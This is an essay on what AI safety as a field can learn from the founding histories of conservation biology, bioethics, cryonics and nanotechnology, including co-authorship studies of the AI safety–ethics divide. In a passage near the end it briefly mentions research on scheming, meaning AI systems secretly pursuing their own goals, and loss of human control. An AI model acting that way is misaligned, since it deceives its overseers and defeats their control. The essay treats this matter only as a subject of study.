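# What AI safety can learn from how conservation biology, bioethics and other crisis disciplines were built

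## What a crisis discipline is, and which fields are compared

A crisis discipline is a field whose practitioners must recommend action before they know all the relevant facts. The American biologist Michael Soulé used the term in 1985 for conservation biology, the study of how to keep species and ecosystems from disappearing, and other writers have since extended it to medicine and climate science. AI safety, meaning research and policy work intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control, also fits the description. Its researchers advise governments and companies about systems that nobody fully understands, and they are building their journals, funding and professional standards as they go. The founders of conservation biology did the same in the 1980s, and the founders of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences,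 did so about a decade earlier. Both groups left a record of their choices and what happened afterward.

### Soulé's definition

Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, explained the idea of a crisis discipline mostly by analogy. Conservation biology is to ecology what surgery is to physiology and war is to political science. Soulé described such fields as "a mixture of science and art". A physiologist can wait for a better experiment, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient has to operate using whatever physiology is known at the time, and a general has to commit troops on partial intelligence.

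The article's main example comes from Western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were moving so fast that the Indonesian government decided to set up a system of national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas on the recommended list, which were included because they looked likely to hold species found nowhere else. Later expeditions confirmed that guess. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981, and development soon ruled out all but minor changes to them. A proper survey beforehand would have been better science, but it might well have come too late. Soulé chose a case in which the guess was right, so the example is better as an illustration of having to act before the evidence is in than as a reason to trust intuition.

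Soulé also drew a diagram that paired conservation biology with cancer biology. Both fields take their questions and methods from many sciences, some of them social. A dashed line between "basic" and "applied" research shows that the border is artificial. When Sridhar asked him in 2019 why he had chosen cancer, Soulé could not remember exactly, and guessed that it was because both names start with C (*Revisiting Soule 1985*, Sridhar 2021). He remembered more clearly the prejudice he was writing against in 1985, when scientists were seen as either pure or applied and applied science was considered second-rate.

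Forestry and fisheries biology were also applied sciences and overlapped with the new field, but Soulé distinguished conservation biology by its goal. Foresters and fisheries managers worked mainly to raise the yield of a few valuable species, whereas conservation biologists wanted whole communities to persist over evolutionary time. Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006) later named this second trait in *A Mission-Driven Discipline*. People in a mission-driven discipline study a subject and also work toward a goal, which determines what their advice is for, whereas "crisis" refers to how soon the advice is needed.

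The crisis label has its critics. Malavasi (2025), in *Beyond crisis and grief*, traces the word to the Greek *krisis*, which Hippocratic doctors used for the point in an illness at which the patient recovers or dies. Unlike surgery and most wars, the loss of species has not ended in the forty years since Soulé wrote, despite a great many emergency interventions. Malavasi argues that permanent emergency pushes conservationists toward treating symptoms and eventually toward resignation. Soulé's original article partly answers this objection, because it describes the field as crisis-oriented but concerned with the long-term viability of whole systems. Malavasi writes only about conservation, but the objection also applies to AI safety, where researchers disagree about what form the danger would take. Some fear a single event in which people lose control of a powerful system. Others expect a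 gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more decisions, which would be a crisis only in the looser modern sense.

### Values among the axioms

Soulé gave conservation biology two sets of postulates. The functional postulates describe how nature works, and he presented them as working propositions based on a mix of evidence, theory and intuition. The normative postulates are statements of value.

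One functional postulate is that below a certain population size, chance outweighs adaptation. A year in which most fawns happen to be male makes little difference to a herd of several thousand deer, but it could wipe out a herd of twenty. Soulé roughly estimated that the probability of extinction from random births and deaths climbs steeply below a threshold of 10 to 30 animals, and that inbreeding does lasting damage at effective sizes under 50 to 100. Effective size is roughly the number of animals that contribute to the next generation's genes. These are empirical claims, and researchers at the National Zoo in Washington had already found harm from inbreeding across captive mammals.

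Soulé's first normative postulate is "Diversity of organisms is good," which he said nobody could test or prove. Its corollary is that the untimely extinction of species is bad, though natural extinction, which new species offset, is not. He also argued that conservation biology protects populations and evolutionary processes, that the suffering of individual animals is a separate matter, and that conservation and animal welfare should therefore stay politically separate. He told Sridhar in 2019 that he held this view, if anything, more strongly than before.

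A recommendation needs both an empirical premise and a normative one. The threshold postulate implies that a herd of twenty will probably vanish, but this prediction leads to advice only when combined with the judgment that losing the herd would be bad. Scientists in most fields leave that judgment unstated or leave it to whoever commissioned the work. Many also hold to what philosophers call the value-free ideal. In its most common version, moral and social values may guide the choice of a research topic or the treatment of subjects, but may not influence what a researcher infers from the evidence. Soulé's normative postulates do not obviously break this rule, since they set goals and do not settle any question of fact. But it was unusual to print them beside the empirical postulates as part of the science.

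Others also treated values as part of the field's foundation. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Odenbaugh, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, a strong influence on Soulé, compared the field to AIDS and cancer research and said that it "uses certain goals and values as axioms". Reed Noss wrote in *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology* that the entire field rests on the assumption that biodiversity is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) notes that writers often compare the field to medicine, because doctors take the well-being of patients as given and conservation biologists do the same with biodiversity. The doctors' assumption is much less controversial, though. According to *On nonepistemic values in conservation biology*, the mixture of science and values has put the discipline at the center of arguments about its scientific credibility.

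Millstein (2024), in *The coevolution of descriptive and evaluative beliefs in Aldo Leopold's thinking*, argues that the values beneath conservation biology can be tested. Soulé took several of his ideas from Leopold, a forester and ecologist. In 1920 Leopold wanted the last wolf in New Mexico killed, because fewer wolves would mean more deer to hunt. Over the next fifteen years he kept receiving reports of starving deer and stripped forests, and he explained some of them away. He changed his mind for good around 1935, when he saw the same damage in carefully managed German forests that had no large predators. By the end of his life he held that wolves had a right to exist. Millstein concludes that many of conservation biology's values have held up against evidence over a long period. The wolf story supports part of this conclusion, because evidence refuted the belief that killing wolves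 serves hunters, but it is harder to see what observation could have shown that wolves have rights.

Soulé came to doubt the postulate he had called the most fundamental, that biotic diversity has intrinsic value, regardless of its use to people. By 2019 he thought such value lay in human psychology, not in nature. *What is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012) had already proposed revised principles that accounted for people's place in nearly every ecosystem, though Soulé disagreed with much of Kareiva's approach. Because the postulates were in print, critics could amend specific claims.

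### Three founding histories

Conservation biology took about nine years to acquire its basic institutions. In August 1978, UC San Diego's *Michael Soule organized International Conference on Research in Conservation Biology* (1978) announced the first meeting under that name and included Soulé's warning that tropical forests were disappearing at 50 acres a minute. According to *The History and Distinctions of Conservation Biology*, academic scientists, zookeepers and wildlife conservationists attended. A second conference, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, ended on May 8, 1985 with a vote to form a professional society, and Soulé published his definition of the field that December. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word "biodiversity" to a forum in Washington in September 1986. The journal *Conservation Biology* published its first issue in May 1987, according to the Society for Conservation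 Biology's *History of the Society*.

Bioethics emerged in the United States in the late 1960s. New procedures such as heart transplants raised questions that doctors had no settled way of answering, and scandals over experiments on human beings discredited the profession's self-regulation. The best known was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Wilson (2011), in *What Can History Do for Bioethics?*, describes the early field as a collaboration of philosophers, theologians, lawyers, sociologists and doctors, which philosophers dominated by the mid-1970s. Private foundations paid for the first research institutes, and federal commissions sought the new experts' advice. The founding period closed in 1979 with the Belmont Report, a federal commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects, and *Principles of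 Biomedical Ethics*, in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed to resolve medical dilemmas by applying four principles: autonomy, non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence and justice.

AI safety has a less definite starting date. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace its intellectual roots to writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 on advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The field took formal shape from the mid-2010s. Its first concern was alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, and a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues helped turn that concern into research problems for engineers. The number of publications has risen steadily since 2016, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. Governments became involved in 2023, when Britain opened a state AI safety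 institute and a US executive order, since revoked, gave many federal offices tasks in AI safety. By 2026 the field shared an annual conference with neighboring disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited largely from its attendees for a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who had worked in the area for an average of 4.4 years.

AI safety's most important neighboring field is AI ethics, which studies the moral and social effects of AI, such as unfairness and surveillance. It grew out of older studies of how algorithms affect society and gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm. Its researchers founded their own conferences, and some of them criticized AI safety as ideologically uniform and too little interested in people whom AI was already hurting. Relations between the two fields range from open confrontation to deliberate efforts to bridge them. *What Is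 AI Safety?* (2025) rejects the division, arguing that if the field's purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, then bias, misinformation and privacy belong to it as fully as alignment does. Soulé faced a similar choice over animal welfare and settled it himself in conservation biology's founding article. Nobody has had the authority to do that for AI safety, and the field still has no settled normative postulate about which harms count.

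Three more fields add contrasts that these histories lack. Climate scientists have long advised governments on a global threat while arguing among themselves about how far to campaign. *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021) lists climate science among existing crisis disciplines. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, is included because it stayed very small, with only about 250 people preserved between the 1960s and 2017. Molecular nanotechnology, a 1980s proposal for tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom, won wide publicity. The funding it might have received then went to more conventional chemistry and materials science, and the word "nanotechnology" came to refer mostly to that work.

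### How far the past can teach

The main earlier attempt to draw lessons of this kind for AI safety is Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which Luke Muehlhauser published in April 2017. It covers field-building, which is deliberate spending and organizing to enlarge a young field through fellowships, centers, conferences and journals. Muehlhauser gathered candidates from Open Philanthropy's earlier research, an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He favored cases that resembled research on AI risk as he and his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and cases with good written histories.

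He described his study of bioethics as fairly thorough. The other seven cases were cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy. He worked faster on these and mostly left out citations to save time. He did not give conservation biology its own case study. Overall, he found that most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, professorships and research centers, have been tried and "often work".

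Muehlhauser hedged all of this heavily. He warned that even the bioethics account might be substantially wrong, since he had only read or skimmed a few published histories, and that the quicker studies were even more likely to contain mistakes. He thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he said this was hard to know and did not try to measure it. His employer, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also had reason to welcome a finding that funding works. It funds AI safety, and he named AI risk as the area where it was most likely to apply the lessons soon. The study is more credible because he included two fields that stalled and insisted that outside conditions explain much of the growth in some others.

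"Often work" is also hard to assess without a count of failures. Even if nine in ten thriving fields began with a conference, that wouldn't show that conferences help unless we knew how many failed fields also began with one. Historians seldom study fields that vanished. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology only partly make up for this lack of evidence, because both stalled but survived with support from philanthropists.

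Participants wrote many of the existing histories. Soulé wrote the account of the society's founding for the first issue of its journal and co-wrote the twenty-year history published there in 2006. In old age he acknowledged to Sridhar that he had no concrete evidence for his belief that the 1985 paper had made a difference. The founders of bioethics tended to remember themselves as critics of medical power, in the spirit of the civil rights movement, but outsiders have challenged that version. Wilson reports the historian Tina Stevens's view that bioethics succeeded because it diffused the challenges of the 1960s and wrote guidelines for technologies that it accepted as inevitable. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, accused such historians of bullying the new kid on the block. Wilson finds both pictures too simple, and points out that the leading British advocates of outside oversight also promised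 that it would help doctors.

Like America, Britain had medical controversies in the 1960s and 1970s, including thalidomide, organ transplants and disputes over the definition of death, but bioethics did not emerge there until the early 1980s. Before then, the lawyers and theologians who discussed medical ethics in Britain left the final decisions to doctors. Wilson attributes the change partly to a Conservative government that wanted to expose the professions to outside scrutiny, an aim that the bioethicists' demands suited. New technology and scandal were evidently not enough by themselves. Conservation biology also had outside help, because the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 had created official demand for biologists' advice years before Soulé called the first conference. A founder who holds a similar conference without such a law in place may get a different result. The political scientist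 Steven Teles, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, drew the same lesson from the conservative legal movement. He warned later reformers against "mimicking rather than learning" from it, because its best organizations were designed to address that movement's particular weaknesses.

Analogies from technology have the same weakness. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and industry had handled them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer found no perfect match, and concluded that the nuclear model suits AI only if dangerous AI takes large resources to build and depends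 on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Likewise, a choice made in founding another field carries over to AI safety to the extent that the circumstances that made it work are present again.

### Where AI safety's circumstances differ

The most obvious difference is how quickly the subject changes. Conservation biologists also had to work urgently, but what they were trying to save changed slowly enough to study. The population thresholds that Soulé cited in 1985 came from papers published around 1980, and animals such as deer had not changed in the meantime. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so by the time a careful study appears, few people may still use the system it describes. This is a particular problem for slow methods, such as research with human subjects. The researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed named shortages of time, money and access to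 participants as the chief obstacles to such research, and a model may be replaced during a year spent recruiting participants.

AI safety also faces an unusually concentrated industry. A handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, build the systems that AI safety researchers worry about most. By contrast, countless farmers, loggers, settlers and officials make the decisions that destroy habitats, and American medicine was spread over thousands of hospitals. A rule that binds a few AI firms could therefore achieve a lot. But the same firms decide who may examine their models, and they employ many of the people best able to do so. Soulé's colleagues worked mostly for universities, zoos and public agencies, and did not depend on logging companies in this way.

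The worst harm that AI safety exists to prevent has not happened. Soulé could cite hundreds of vertebrate extinctions over the previous few centuries, few if any of them natural, and bioethicists had Tuskegee. AI has caused lesser harms, but no system has escaped human control with catastrophic results. Tech Policy Press found that only a very small fraction of AI safety papers deal explicitly with extinction. Conservation biologists also relied on forecasts, but when Soulé expected millions of species to disappear within a lifetime, he was extrapolating from losses already counted. Forecasts of a catastrophic loss of control over AI have to rest on theory, experiments and smaller failures, with no earlier catastrophe of the same kind to check them against.

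## How bioethics won authority from doctors and other new fields failed to win it

Bioethicists gained influence over medical decisions by acquiring what sociologists call jurisdiction, a profession's recognized authority to decide a certain kind of question. Without it, they could have published articles for decades while doctors still made every decision at the bedside. In the United States, bioethicists gained jurisdiction over medical ethics from doctors between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also sought recognition, but in subjects where established scientists were already active, and they mostly failed to get it. AI safety has had some success and some failure in gaining recognition.

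### How medical ethics changed hands

For most of the twentieth century, Americans presumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. Doctors saw it as a practical matter of competently doing what was best for the patient. New machines made that harder. The Scribner shunt let people with failed kidneys stay on dialysis indefinitely, but there were too few places, so in 1961 a committee in Seattle began choosing who would be treated. Nothing in medical training could settle whether a young mother deserved a place more than an older man. Albert Jonsen dates the birth of bioethics to that committee (Piarulli 2012, *Forming Bioethics*).

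Scandal added to the pressure. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, published 22 examples of researchers risking subjects' lives without their informed consent. The Tuskegee study is more famous, but the general public learned of it only in 1972 (Stevens, 2014, *The History of Bioethics*). By then the field's first two institutes, the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had opened. Tuskegee therefore cannot explain why bioethics began, though it may help explain why the first federal bioethics commission met in 1974.

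Some doctors asked outsiders for help. In 1957 the International Congress of Anesthesiology asked Pope Pius XII when doctors should try to resuscitate a patient and when they should stop. In 1966 a speaker at a national congress on medical ethics told his colleagues that the problems their new treatments caused were theological, social and legal, and recommended that they work with clergy.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' main professional body, offered little guidance. According to the historian Robert Baker, whose book *Before Bioethics* (2013) Open Philanthropy quotes at length, the AMA took a laissez-faire approach to ethics from 1903 through the 1970s. Its nineteenth-century leaders had used the code of ethics to persecute supposed heretics such as homeopaths, and the 1903 revision was a reaction against those leaders. From then on, the AMA described its principles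 as standards by which a physician "may determine the propriety of his conduct" and left their interpretation to each doctor's conscience. Baker adds that its campaigns against Medicare, Medicaid and the racial integration of medicine also distracted it. A judge or senator who wanted the profession's position on switching off a respirator could not get an authoritative answer.

*Bioethics as a Governance Practice* summarizes the historian David Rothman's account of the congressional hearings that led to the first national commissions. Doctors and scientists who testified denied that the politicians' concerns were relevant, suggested that outsiders were not competent to discuss them, and implied that appearing before the committee was a waste of their time. The frustrated politicians created commissions on which doctors were a minority. By then the early bioethicists had spent several years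 studying these questions full time, so the commissions and the courts had experts to consult.

Medical schools changed next. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that answered required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen taught nothing on the subject, and 56 touched on it in related courses such as legal medicine. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years, and in a 2008 survey all 59 schools did. Publishers had produced no textbooks while no school required the subject, because there was no market for them. When schools suddenly needed one, Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was available. A generation of doctors therefore learned to discuss ethics in terms of its four principles rather than the AMA's code.

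Hospital ethics committees, which advise staff and families on difficult cases, spread even faster. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals, only 4.3 percent had one. Two years later, by Baker's figures, 60 percent of hospitals did. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the survey covered only hospitals with more than 200 beds and Baker's figure appears to cover hospitals in general. But large hospitals set up committees first, so that difference alone would tend to understate the growth.

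Bioethicists did not bring this about alone, since hospitals had legal and administrative reasons to want the ethical advice that bioethicists could supply. Most of the early committees dated from around 1977, the year after the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the family of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a permanent coma-like state, could have her respirator removed. A presidential commission then encouraged other hospitals to follow and published a model law for setting up committees, an idea the AMA had opposed. *Evidence-based bioethics* also mentions the Baby Doe case, a dispute over withholding surgery from a newborn with Down syndrome, and the role of hospital accreditation. The accrediting body began requiring committees or an equivalent in 1988, which was too late to have caused the jump but helped make them nearly universal.

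### Testing the vacuum explanation

Baker thinks the AMA's silence explains why Americans invented bioethics. In his account, the AMA had in effect barred itself from ruling on ethics, which left a "vacuum of moral authority", and legislators, judges and officials turned to whoever would fill it. He points out that other countries also had new technology and scandals, so these alone don't explain why bioethics began in America.

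In Europe, medical societies had never stopped making rulings, and according to Baker this kept bioethicists there in a secondary role. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly rationed scarce dialysis by limiting it to younger patients, so it never needed a committee like Seattle's. The British case also shows that a profession can keep jurisdiction and use it badly, since older patients could hardly object to a rule they did not know about.

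The contrast between America and Europe faded later. According to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*, British academics from philosophy, law and the social sciences began helping to regulate medicine and science in the 1980s. By Baker's own account, British doctors had not abandoned medical ethics. Wilson's explanation is that a Conservative government wanted outside scrutiny of the professions, which does not require doctors to have left a vacuum. Comparing the United States with two or three European countries also cannot show that the AMA's policy was the cause, because these countries differ in many other ways, such as how they pay for health care and how often patients sue.

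Baker describes a medical profession that was absent, while Rothman describes one that was present and obstructive. Both can be right, because the profession's witnesses rejected outside judgment while its main organization offered no collective judgment of its own. That was probably the worst combination for keeping control. Baker's later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, tells what he calls a counter-history, which credits dissenters and whistleblowers who challenged the medical establishment. This adds to the vacuum account more than it contradicts it, since someone had to make the profession's silence embarrassing.

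Jonsen, who helped found bioethics, describes its first members as pioneers who gradually built a discipline out of vague public concern. Stevens asks why hospitals and officials chose to adopt it, and thinks it defused political criticism and eased the acceptance of new technologies. As part of her evidence, she cites a contact at the federal health department who warned the Hastings Center in 1971 that administrators would not be very interested unless the center helped to resolve problems as well as analyze them. This is good evidence that officials wanted usable answers, but weaker evidence that bioethics eased the acceptance of the technologies, because patients who needed a kidney might have accepted transplants anyway.

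Others besides doctors lost authority. Stevens argues that secular principles displaced the religious advisers whom doctors had consulted in the 1950s. The sociologist John Evans studied the struggle for jurisdiction among factions within bioethics.

These histories disagree about the doctors' role, but in all of them powerful institutions wanted answers that the profession was not supplying. Bioethicists had answers that people could use. Piarulli says Beauchamp and Childress's book succeeded because readers could easily apply its method to real cases, whether or not the underlying theory was correct. The field's narrow subject also helped. In 1970 the biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter had proposed bioethics as a "science of survival" that would draw on ecology and medicine to guide decisions in a looming environmental crisis. That would have been a crisis discipline much like Soulé's. The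 Kennedy Institute's narrower version, which dealt mostly with moral dilemmas in medicine, prevailed instead. Stevens thinks this favored professional work over activism. It also suited hospitals, which had to make decisions about such dilemmas and rarely needed an expert on human survival.

### Why cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stalled

Cryonicists and molecular nanotechnologists had no such opening, because the experts best placed to judge their claims had not neglected their own fields. Cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures, were best placed to judge freezing, and chemists were best placed to judge atom-by-atom assembly.

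In Open Philanthropy's case studies, Muehlhauser found that advocates of both ideas made the same mistakes. They wrote for a broad popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of media attention. This annoyed established scientists, who thought their own better-supported work deserved the attention more. Some also wrongly suspected that large grants had followed the publicity. The advocates made matters worse by openly dismissing the neighboring sciences, their most natural source of recruits and research money.

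Cryobiologists responded with what sociologists call boundary work, marking certain people or claims as outside legitimate science. According to a history by a cryonicist, they repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryobiologists' professional societies passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to keep new ones out. Cryobiologists also urged California's funeral board to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warns that the historian may be biased, since he belonged to the group under attack.

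When President George W. Bush signed the National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003, its organizers largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology.

A simpler explanation for both failures is that scientists doubted the central claims. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's assemblers. Muehlhauser concedes that this doubt might entirely explain the slow growth. His two cases cannot separate the explanations, because both fields made doubtful claims and had bad relations with neighboring fields. It would help to have a case in which a new field insulted its neighbors but made arguments they could check.

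Law and economics, which Muehlhauser also studied, is close to such a case. Its members used economic reasoning to analyze legal rules, and they openly dismissed the work of other legal scholars. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that someone like Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining that everybody in it was "100 percent wrong". The specialists would reply that they were only 80 percent wrong. The field still flourished, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended its seminars. The comparison with cryonics is imperfect because law and economics had wealthy backers, which cryonics mostly lacked. But legal scholars could also test Posner's arguments against cases they already knew, while cryonicists were asking biologists to trust the medicine of a distant century. Cryonics and nanotechnology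 probably did lose some allies by dismissing other scientists, but they seem to have lost more because they offered nothing those scientists could check.

### AI safety and academic machine learning

AI safety began with several of the same habits. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings on existential risk, and his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics considered the field "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

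The distance was partly the safety researchers' own choice. In 2023 Krueger described why those outside universities did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that covered what mistakes their community had made. Common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical argument, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. The same criticisms would apply to cryonics. The interviews are evidence of what insiders regret, not of what slowed the field down, and they included nobody from MIRI, which many of the respondents criticized.

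AI safety then entered universities, which cryonics never did. In 2016, the year of the paper by Amodei and colleagues, the well-known computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety center at Berkeley. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

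Better manners explain little of this change, because many of the insular habits persist. Many researchers still post their findings first on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's circle, and *Transformer* describes people who live with, date and hire one another. But AI models became far more capable over the same years, so worries about advanced AI looked less like science fiction, and safety researchers could now run experiments on systems that resembled the ones they feared. Better evidence and more checkable work arrived together, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, AI safety's history supports the view that cryonics and nanotechnology stalled mainly because they lacked evidence.

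Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, still complain that newcomers to this work ignore mainstream venues and "rediscover" existing methods. Another group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. They argue that a tight-knit group that expects to find rogue behavior is prone to read too much into what it sees. These critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments, so their objection is more useful to the field than the cryobiologists' hostility was to cryonics.

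### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Bioethicists came from several disciplines but formed one field, whereas researchers who worry about AI have mostly formed two, AI ethics and AI safety. Many in AI ethics argue that research on speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on present harms. Some in AI safety reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to implement in a model.

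Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, and had a language model discard the false matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and just 609 matched both.

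For the main analysis, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Among them, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors on the same side of the divide. Random mixing would give about half, since the two sides are similar in size. The figure was 73.5 percent for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those that involved an ethics researcher. Co-author chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

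The split is real, but the 83.1 percent figure probably overstates it. In the network, 51 percent of authors had a mixed record, with work that matched terms from both fields. Yet the three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration counted was between two people who had each been assigned to a single field. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 percent. The authors with mixed records must have been either left out of this calculation or assigned to one field, so we can learn little from the figure about the people who most plainly belong to both.

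Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between them. But the share was still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how scientists ordinarily collaborate, with a few prolific people linking everyone else, and has little to do with a quarrel between safety and ethics.

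*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the subjects of AI ethics and AI safety research, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. It found that AI ethics researchers have mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and AI safety researchers with anticipating risks from future capabilities. Both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from a list of 35 laboratories and other sources. Some of the difference between the two sets may reflect how the papers were selected.

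Roytburg and Miller also describe boundary work in both AI safety and AI ethics, in arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. Cryobiologists could push cryonicists out because they controlled the professional societies. Neither AI field has such power over the other, so each has built its own institutions, and governments hear from both. Roytburg and Miller see the result in policy documents. International reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and catastrophic risk, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics gives detailed guidance on fairness and does not address long-term catastrophes. The early bioethicists had a similar range of backgrounds, but they came to share a textbook and a vocabulary, so a hospital that asked two of them for advice would at least have heard both discuss the same four principles.

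### Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography

While Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community holds together in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They call the community an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its main ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

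In their account, these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Members with similar histories work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so the community's ideas keep reaching decision-makers. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes the findings, the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and a relatively small group has outsized influence on policy. The community also risks becoming a monoculture, and *Epistemic Norms* proposes to reduce that risk with a formal code requiring researchers to document and share their work so that outsiders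 could challenge it.

Ahmed has since become more critical. In an interview for UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that roughly a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, which could lead readers to mistake a niche view for the consensus. She also objected to philanthropic programs that place journalists in major newsrooms.

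The ethnography is persuasive about how the ideas spread, but it does not show whether they are true. A close-knit group can be right, and bioethicists also formed a small circle whose members worked at the same few institutes and advised the same commissions. Improvements in AI itself could also explain the influence of AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues note that policymakers in Europe and America turned to the community within about a year of 2022, when large donations arrived. ChatGPT introduced the public to capable chatbots during the same months, so the timing does not separate the effect of good organization from that of events.

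### Vacuum or jurisdiction at the frontier labs

Baker wrote about doctors, and applying his argument to AI companies goes beyond what he claimed, but it fits one part of the history of AI safety well. Academic computer scientists neglected catastrophic AI risk for about two decades, much as the AMA neglected ethics. When governments wanted advice on that risk, they found a small community of outsiders who had studied little else.

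Frontier labs have behaved more like the Dutch medical association than the AMA. They have kept AI safety work in-house and can negotiate with governments as the recognized experts. Their leaders warn in public that the models they are building could be catastrophic, and present their own safety research as part of the answer. By employing so many of the experts, the labs also keep potential critics on staff. According to Transformer, companies do a growing share of the work on making models safe, and Krueger says many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the best models.

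A medical association, however, does not employ most of its members. A former OpenAI employee told *Transformer* about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched research papers for unflattering implications before publication. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue more broadly, in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI"*, that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, publishing through a university would not make a researcher fully independent of the companies.

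Bioethicists gained a say in questions that medical knowledge could not settle, such as who should get a scarce treatment or when to stop one, while diagnosis and surgery stayed with doctors. AI safety also mixes technical questions with questions of values. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a technical question, and the company that trained the model usually has the best evidence. How much risk the public should bear so that the company can release the model is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. AI companies largely decide both, and their advantage on the technical question makes it easier for them to keep deciding the other.

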